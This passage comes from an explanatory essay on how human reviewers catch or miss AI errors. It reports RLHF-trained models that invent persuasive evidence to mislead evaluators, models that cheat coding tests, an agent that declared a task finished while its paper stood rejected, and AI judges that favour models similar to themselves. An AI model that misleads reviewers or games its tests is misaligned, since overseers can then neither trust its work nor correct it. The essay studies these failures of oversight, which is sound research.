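| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 42% |
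| 2 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 36% |
| 3 | 34 | 3 | 37 | 33% |

After three rounds, the system makes far fewer errors, but more than nine in ten of them are type A. Although the miss rate has risen from 50% to 67%, the number of errors that would get past the next review has fallen from 100 to about 25, so by this measure the training has helped. The danger is that reviewers who now find only 12 errors, down from 100, may conclude that the system is nearly error-free, when they have missed about twice as many as they found.

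Type A in this calculation could be either human-like or alien errors. If a type of error passes review with probability *p*, a fraction *pⁿ* of it is left after *n* rounds, so even a modest difference in pass rates grows quickly, and the errors that remain are increasingly the type reviewers are worse at catching. We can replace the 70% and 30% with the invented rates from the earlier three-step example. If reviewers examine every passage but share people's misconceptions, three rounds leave about 32 human-like errors out of 100 and hardly any alien ones. If they have a correct answer key but look only where people tend to go wrong, about 2 human-like errors and 37 alien ones remain.

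The model assumes that pass rates stay fixed and that no new errors appear, and both assumptions are doubtful. Reviewers may improve with practice or tire as they find fewer errors. Training also changes an AI's general tendencies rather than deleting errors one at a time, so an AI that loses approval for a clumsy wrong answer can regain it either by answering correctly or by making the wrong answer more convincing. If a fifth of the errors caught in each round came back as type A, 56 type A errors would remain after three rounds instead of 34.

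A reviewer with different blind spots would do better than the people whose ratings trained the model. Someone who catches 70% of type A errors and 30% of type B would find about 25 of the last 37, twice as many as the original reviewers. Organisations therefore have a reason to choose a different sort of person for the final check than those who supplied the feedback. How much this helps depends on whether the blind spots are specific to one group or common to people in general.

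### Before and after training on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second program to predict those ratings, and then adjust the model to score well with that program. The model therefore learns to give answers that the program predicts people will rate highly, and people's ratings are themselves only a proxy for correctness.

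The researchers used two tasks. In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained two versions of this model, one on an earlier study's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to difficult coding problems.

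The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten, and could also run the code and write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Training signal | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
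|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: public votes on chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: stand-in for human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, whereas the selection model predicts that it would at least reduce the number of errors. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, each question had a single wrong option, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times. Only the argument for it changed, and that change raised approval by about 24 percentage points.

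Before training, the models' arguments often made the error easy to see. In one, the model first defended option A and ended up defending option B. After training, the models argued more consistently and invented more persuasive evidence, such as statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Their wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs were also harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

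Evaluators missed more errors, but not because they tried less. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. With the model trained on ratings of similar arguments, readers were wrong in 58.5% of their judgements, which is worse than guessing at random. Different people gave the ratings that shaped the models and judged the models later, which suggests at least some blind spots are widely shared.

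Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. They had to rely on the model's argument, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The study also used small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller in current systems, which developers train on many more kinds of feedback.

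Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The method they used almost perfectly identifies flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own models' wrong answers. Misleading answers that emerge from ordinary training may therefore leave different internal traces from those that researchers deliberately train a model to give.

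### A coding agent whose mistakes pass the checks

People reviewing an agent's work can often run what it made as well as read what it wrote. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

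Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found it. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

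In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often in ways that could not have exposed the problem. For example, one task was to total a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the code would return the full charge when the balance should be zero.

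In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those tasks and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways. If producing such evidence counts as examination, the rates were roughly 49% for examination, 86% for recognition and 87% for repair, so most failures occurred at examination. These figures probably understate examination and overstate recognition, because someone who read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong would have left no evidence of reading it.

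After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely than before to run extra checks. Either their checks had become better targeted or they had come to expect a trap. A visible failure in the agent's work seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This contrasts with the lasting increase in checking that Reichenbach and colleagues found, but the figure of 1 in 11 comes from only six people.

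The study is evidence about how people respond to wrong work that looks finished, but not about how training on approval produces such work, because the researchers planted the defects. The defects also weren't clearly alien, since a human programmer could easily forget refunds. The overall rate would change with a different set of tasks, since participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in another task.

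### Training on tests and proofs

Developers can avoid training on approval by rewarding a model for code that passes tests or for a proof that a computer has verified. A persuasive explanation doesn't increase either reward. This is a good objection wherever the reward matches what people want. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on what counts as correct. Proving a mathematical result is one of their examples.

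Wen and colleagues also have evidence for the objection. They trained other models with true correctness as the reward, which for programming meant passing all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. So the convincing errors came from a reward that didn't match true correctness, not from reinforcement learning by itself.

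Tests can leave the same gap. In the main programming experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, rather than for human ratings, because they had noticed that people check code with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 and 0.63). The trained model then wrote wrong programs that also passed tests it had never seen, which the evaluators made up during the review. A small set of tests misses some errors, as a reviewer does, and when the same kind of person writes the tests and reviews the code, both are likely to miss the same errors.

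A model may also pass a test without attempting the task, for instance with code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. Bowkis and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The rate on ordinary tasks may be much lower. But if cheating succeeds during training, the reward reinforces it. The reviewer then sees passed tests, which would be good evidence of care from most human programmers.

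Formal proof can rule out more errors than testing because it covers every case, but like the tests of the calendar function, it is only as good as the specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function with a proof that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the proof is valid. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An omission like this is easy to spot in a one-line specification but much harder to spot in one that runs to many pages.

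Much work has no adequate test to train on. It takes judgement to decide whether an experiment measures a model's honesty, or how far a result will generalise. Some tasks that seem well defined also require such judgements. An agent that tests another model for dangerous behaviour can run every test correctly, but it also has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

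Some of these errors come to light later without any reviewer. A bad forecast fails, or other researchers can't build on a false result. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields correct themselves in this way, but they worry about safety assessments of advanced AI because a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may release it before anything reveals the mistake. Errors in ordinary work can also do harm before they are corrected, since someone has to act on the wrong answer before its consequences can expose it.

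## How the comparison changes as models grow more capable

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be easier or harder for reviewers to catch. That depends on which kinds of mistakes disappear first, whether a model repeats its mistakes across attempts, how often reviewers encounter mistakes, and whether reviewers can still judge the work.

### Which mistakes disappear first

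Models have mostly stopped repeating famous myths in their direct answers, and they have also stopped making some everyday misreadings. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave 120 people short puzzles. In one, Cleo kisses Alice and Mary kisses them both, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, because nobody is described as kissing her. People who could reread the puzzle while answering were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could not. Participants did worse when the question was about something people usually do to each other, such as kissing or hugging, because they tended to assume that the other person had done the same in return.

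Two weaker chatbots, Bard and Gemini-2, also did worse on these questions. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 beat even the people who could reread. So on this task, stronger models had mostly stopped making a mistake that people still make. A model can also lean the same way as people without making the mistake. Llama-2-70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every puzzle, but it was less certain about the kissing and hugging.

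Trivial failures have become less common as well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe images. On both sets of images, the newest type, language models that also take images as input, made fewer errors of every kind, including overlooking objects and describing objects that weren't there. But many failures on easy visual tasks remain, as the tests of repeated looking showed.

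In text, results on Dutch word puzzles suggest that the remaining errors are increasingly on puzzles people also find hard, but in tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 had improved mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No published study seems to compare models' errors with people's, item by item, across several generations of models.

The closest substitute is LeGris and colleagues' study of ARC puzzles, which compares stronger and weaker configurations of two models. The table shows how much shorter the faulty rules were than a baseline, and how many errors came from basing the answer on the wrong feature.

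| | Puzzles solved | Faulty rules shorter by | Errors from the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| People | 60% | 14% | 45% |

Whether stronger models look more human here depends on the type of error. Stronger models oversimplify about as much as people do, while weaker ones oversimplify far more. But the stronger models choose the wrong feature more often than people, and the weaker configurations are closer to the human rate. Small differences mean little because the human figures cover more puzzles than the figures for the models' errors.

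LeGris and colleagues' classifiers may have performed poorly on the stronger configurations because those configurations make errors more like people's, or because they make fewer errors for a classifier to learn from. The method reproduced 1,565 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort but only 296 from Qwen.

Review would become harder, whether errors are human-like or alien, if more of them came from faulty rules that fit every example in the puzzle and give a wrong answer only on the final grid. A reviewer who tests such a rule against the examples will find nothing wrong with it. These rules accounted for about 7% of Qwen's errors and 3% of GPT-OSS-120B's at its low setting.

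### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

Asking a model the same question again can expose an erratic mistake but not a consistent one, so how useful this check is depends on how often models repeat their mistakes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is erratic. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

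error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it reflects mistakes the model keeps making. Variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

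The table shows this calculation for one question with four options. It uses squared error, one of three versions the researchers tried. Each answer is represented by four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for each of the others.

| Thirty answers to one question | Error | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 15 right, 15 the same wrong option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
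| 15 right, 5 for each wrong option | 1.00 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 29 right, 1 wrong | 0.07 | 0.002 | 97% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was erratic. When the researchers split a model's attempts at the same science question or software repair by length, the longer half was more erratic but about equally accurate, so the pattern was not just a result of harder questions taking longer.

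The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They counted a question as hard if the largest model reasoned about it for a long time, so these may not be the questions people find hard.

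Critics have objected to both results. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that the findings on size are mixed and lean the other way. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, larger ones were less erratic on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also points out that a nearly perfect model can have a very high error-incoherence, as in the last row of the table. A reply on behalf of the researchers concedes that some of the claims about AI safety went too far and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which it describes more precisely as the consistency of errors across samples.

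The result on length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one can, so the extra variety would come from the questions rather than from the models. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single measure of inconsistency hides at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

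These objections matter less to reviewers than to people predicting how advanced AI will behave. A reviewer mainly needs to know whether another attempt would give a different answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question half the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three further attempts will give a different answer. If it gives that wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance is 14%.

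Averaging many answers also reduces erratic error. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is practical for a short question, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't usually start again from the same point.

Human-like and alien errors can both be consistent, so consistency doesn't distinguish them. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people's errors were broadly consistent when the same problem came up again, and a model can misread the same kind of picture every time. Hägele and colleagues didn't sort errors by whether people would make them, so the consistent errors that larger models still made on easy questions could be misconceptions, alien errors or mistakes in the answer key.

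### When errors become rare

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, much as a security officer looks for weapons in scanned bags. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they give up sooner. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper, applies this finding to human review of AI, arguing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them.

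In a hypothetical example, a new model cuts errors from 100 to 10 per 1,000 items, and reviewers, who now seldom find anything, catch 40% of errors, down from 70%.

| Per 1,000 items | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 70 | 4 |
| Missed | 30 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |

The miss rate doubles, but only a fifth as many errors get through, so the organisation is still better off unless it produces more than five times as much work. Some of the increases Naito cites are smaller than that. Researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24 to 89%, depending on field and background, and patent applications in Japan in December 2025 were 2.7 times the previous month's number. An agent that replaces a person could exceed a fivefold increase much more easily.

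Rarity may reduce detection of alien errors more than detection of human-like ones. If nine of the ten remaining errors are human-like, a reviewer will rarely see an alien one and has little reason to look for it. People doing visual search also know what the target looks like, whereas a reviewer may not know what form an alien error will take. Neither point has been tested directly, and rarity could instead affect alien errors less if they are so odd that even an inattentive reader notices them.

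Reviewers also make mistakes, and these do more harm as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions with 85% accuracy, like the people who could reread the puzzles, and rejects any AI answer that differs from their own. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and the two make errors independently, the reviewer will reject 17 wrong answers and 147 right ones. Replacing every rejected answer would lower accuracy from 98% to 85%.

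Reviewers do reject correct answers in practice. Rakshit and colleagues took their puzzles from an earlier study, whose researchers had marked 840 written answers from language models, and had other people judge the same answers. For 191 answers that the researchers had marked wrong, at least 80% of the new judges said the answer was right. For 54 that the researchers had marked right, at least 80% said it was wrong. One answer the researchers rejected only repeated the puzzle's statement that Molly had laughed at Andrew. A reviewer who learns that most of their rejections are mistaken may stop trusting their own judgement, even when they are right.

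### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

Bastani and Cachon argue that keeping human supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Checking an item takes effort the reviewer values at $1, and a proper check catches 70% of errors. The employer can see whether the final result is right but not whether the reviewer has checked it, so it pays a bonus for each right result.

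If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a right result by seven percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1 ÷ 0.07, or about $14, to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking adds only 0.7 points and the bonus must be about $143. The employer would pay it on nearly every item, mostly for results that would have been right without a check.

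Paying for each error caught is cheaper. The bonus per error would still have to rise from $14 to $143, but the expected cost would stay at $1 per item. The employer would need to confirm that each reported error is real, which is difficult when the reviewer knows the work better. If the employer plants errors, it already knows where those are. Adding 40 planted errors to every 1,000 items would give the reviewer 50 to find instead of ten, and would lower the bonus to about $29. Planted errors might also counteract the effect seen in visual search. Some would need to be alien, or reviewers would practise finding only human-like errors.

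### Two papers judged by people who knew the question

So far, the reviewer has been able to recognise an error by examining it closely enough. As models take on harder work, fewer people can do so.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had them write their own papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The reviewers were unusually well prepared because they had written the original papers and spent months on the same questions. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

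Most of the errors they caught were ones that human researchers also make. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembled the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example". In the other paper, the agent appeared to have picked its test cases by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular. Both papers were hard to read, even after the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite them more clearly.

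The less human-like failures were in how the agents worked. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, although an automatic review had just rejected its paper again. A person would probably have kept working. Kirgis and colleagues found these failures by reading the agents' logs. Someone with only the finished paper could see that the experiments were too small, but not that the agent could have run larger ones. In a second test on one of the questions, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its whole model budget in just over two days. It also relied on underpowered experiments.

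The study can't give a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the errors in the two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the study shows that people can recognise serious errors in an agent's research when they know the subject this well.

Ordinary peer review offers less protection. NeurIPS, where the original authors had submitted their papers, tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Expert reviewers could have recognised these alien errors by searching for the cited papers, so they probably missed them because they didn't check the references.

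### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant enough.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. The company revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica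 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected it.

Mathematicians often make sign errors, and the problems in the other 14 manuscripts sound like those that referees find in human papers. None of these reports describes an error that looks clearly alien. But people tend to find the kinds of errors they know how to look for, so the errors caught early may not be typical of the rest.

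The terms human-like and alien are also hard to apply here, because very few people can attempt these problems. A sign error is a familiar type of mistake, but nobody knows whether a mathematician working on this proof would have made it in the same place.

The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are about 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because most of the work has had little outside scrutiny. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which could help reviewers see what kinds of mathematics it gets wrong.

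Some manuscripts were so hard to read that reviewers could not begin to check them for errors. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Doing so would stop any error in the paper, but it would also discard the result if it was correct. The number of manuscripts makes careful reading harder still. If a specialist needed two weeks for each one, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years.

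### Arguments that nobody can follow

Bowkis and colleagues expect that some future AI research will be beyond any human reviewer. Its arguments might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Errors in such arguments would be impossible to identify, so the probability of recognition would fall towards zero for both human-like and alien errors, and closer examination wouldn't help.

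The cases from 2026 don't yet support this prediction. The mathematician who gave up on his favourite problem may have been reading a badly written proof rather than one beyond human understanding. A clearer rewrite might make the proof checkable, but if the rewrite changes the argument, a reviewer could be checking something the model didn't prove.

Even if people can't follow an argument, they can sometimes test its implications, such as a prediction about an experiment. For work that lacks such a test, Bowkis and colleagues describe one way errors could spread. People now usually define the measures that agents try to improve. If agents come to define those measures too, a hidden flaw in a measure will affect all the later work that relies on it.

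Researchers could study this problem with existing models by using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. They could put human-like and alien errors into the same piece of work and give it to reviewers with different levels of training. If reviewers became worse at spotting human-like errors before alien ones as the work got harder for them, shared misconceptions would be the greater concern with stronger models. But novices might miss both kinds equally.

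### Which kind would come to dominate

Which kind makes up most of the missed errors depends on how many of each the model makes as well as on the two miss rates. Human-like errors are the majority when

*H* ÷ *A* > *m*ₐ ÷ *m*ₕ

where *H* and *A* are the numbers of human-like and alien errors, and *m*ₕ and *m*ₐ are their miss rates. With the invented rates from the earlier three-step example, the two miss rates are almost equal in ordinary review, so whichever kind the model makes more often will dominate. If reviewers examine every passage, alien errors would have to be nearly five times as common to form the majority. If reviewers have a correct answer key but still look where people tend to fail, human-like errors would have to be about two and a half times as common.

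Human-like errors are therefore likely to be more common than alien ones where people read all of the output and the difficulty lies in judgement, as when the agent generalised from a few failed tests. Automatic checks would increase the share of human-like errors if they remove trivial failures, such as broken references, before anyone reads the work. Training on approval from people who share the final reviewers' beliefs would also increase it.

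Alien errors are more likely to dominate in long reports that reviewers only spot-check, especially reports that mix text with charts and photographs. Developers can test for known misconceptions and train models to avoid them, but they can't list every strange mistake in advance. Misplaced trust of the kind Vafa and colleagues studied would add to the problem, since a reviewer who has seen a model prove a theorem may not think to check whether it read a bar chart correctly.

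## Whether a second AI helps the reviewer catch either kind

The accountant who has one afternoon to check a 60-page report could first give it to a second AI, which might help with both kinds of error. The second model may contain information the reviewer lacks, for instance that teaching to learning styles has no proven benefit, and so expose a human-like error. It can also read every line, including the list of offices, and so expose an alien error. In the formula for the catch rate, the added information would raise *r* and the full reading would raise *s*.

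Neither benefit is certain. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, it won't catch them. And a reviewer who defers to the second model can adopt its mistakes on points they would have judged correctly alone.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions with up to ten options, and their wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

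When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. The paper's regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy would give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two models one standard deviation above average on about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

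A reviewer also needs to know how often both models are wrong. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the first one's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 30% of the first model's errors, gives a different wrong answer to 20%, and gives the right answer to 50%. Comparing the two models' answers would flag the 70% of errors where they differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions:

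similarity = (*c* − *c*₀) ÷ (1 − *c*₀)

Here *c* is how often two models choose the same option, right or wrong, and *c*₀ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would. (The researchers used the probability each model gave each option, not only its final choice.) If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, *c*₀ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.813. If they agree on 88% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.36. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

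Both papers report this trend but differ on whether question difficulty could explain it. Goel and colleagues think it could not, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, noting that both measures treat all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models in particular may choose those. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, since several good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

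In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made strongly correlated errors on estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items made little difference. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, but Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company or architecture raised agreement by two to eight percentage points.

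Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted, by roughly 9 to 17% of the largest possible excess. The excess was smaller for models whose free-form writing shared less structure, which could help an organisation choose a second model. The reason for a shared error matters less to a reviewer, though, because a wrong answer that every model tends to choose will get past the second one too.

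It is unclear whether the strongest current models still make more similar errors than weaker ones do. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a catch, and the five most similar pairs all consisted of weaker models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the paper measures similarity by dividing the number of questions both models fail by the number at least one of them fails. If one model fails 50 questions and a stronger one fails ten of the same questions and no others, the score is 0.2, even though the weaker model shares all of the stronger model's errors and would catch none of them.

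Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrated them because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

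None of these studies separated human-like errors from alien ones, and two models could share errors of either kind. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. They also share weaknesses that people lack. For example, all six leading models failed most of the tests that required looking repeatedly. A second model would probably notice that Lyon is not in Belgium, but it might miscount the objects in a photograph as the first one did.

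### Are people's errors less like a model's?

Ghanem argues that a person is a better check on a model than another model is, because people and models learn from different data, by different processes and for different purposes. He considers the objection that people share errors too, since they read the same textbooks and copy the same habits. He replies that reviewers can share errors with one another, as long as their errors overlap less with the model's than a second model's would. He cites experiments in which inputs altered to fool AI classifiers affected people only under severe time limits, and then much less than they affected the classifiers. Those alterations were deliberate attacks, so the experiments are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Ghanem accepts that the overlap has to be measured for each pair of reviewer and model.

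Shi, Christ and colleagues tested whether AI help improves human judgements in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). They recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a task, others whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and three others answered it in each of two conditions with AI help. Each group of three formed a committee, whose answer was the most common of the three.

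Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, including 12.7% that the committee got right, so both were wrong on the remaining 22%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13%.

| Out of 1,000 items | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 220 | 130 |
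| Only Sonnet wrong | 127 | 217 |
| Only the committee wrong | 155 | 245 |
| Both right | 498 | 408 |

The committee was wrong on 63% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 24% of the items that it got right. This overlap is large, but it isn't necessarily evidence of shared misconceptions, because some items are hard for everyone. The researchers also accepted datasets with up to 10% of the answer key wrong, so the committee and Sonnet may both have been right on some items marked wrong.

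The errors of two models overlapped even more. On the items Shi and colleagues kept for testing, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.41 for committees and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. The paper's accuracy figures for those items imply that Gemini was right on about 24% of Sonnet's errors and the committee on about 37%, although the committee was slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. This supports Ghanem's argument, at least for these two models and people who answer on their own.

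Some of the errors that only Sonnet made look alien. In one group of household tasks, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. People presumably recognise household dangers from experience. Shi and colleagues did not report how many individuals got each item right, so we can't tell how many of Sonnet's errors almost no person would make.

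### When the raters had AI help

In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The candidates were in random order, and raters did not see how confident Sonnet was in each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers.

The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The last two rows follow from the paper's other figures.

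| | Sonnet's candidates: without help | With help | Gemini's subtasks: without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Committee right where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Committee right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| φ between committee and model | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but review got much worse. Out of 1,000 items, committees without help would have corrected 127 of Sonnet's errors, while committees with help would have corrected only about 71. People who had seen Sonnet's candidates made errors about as similar to Sonnet's as Gemini's were.

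This loss must include errors that people would not have made by themselves, since committees without help had got those items right. In the household tasks, for example, accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The help was supposed to supply missing knowledge, but it made people worse at catching mistakes they could already recognise.

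Some raters deferred to the AI despite their doubts. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after getting tips from an insider and mentioned the tips in its report to the manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and three raters without help agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers and all chose "deceptive", but they were less confident on average than the raters without help.

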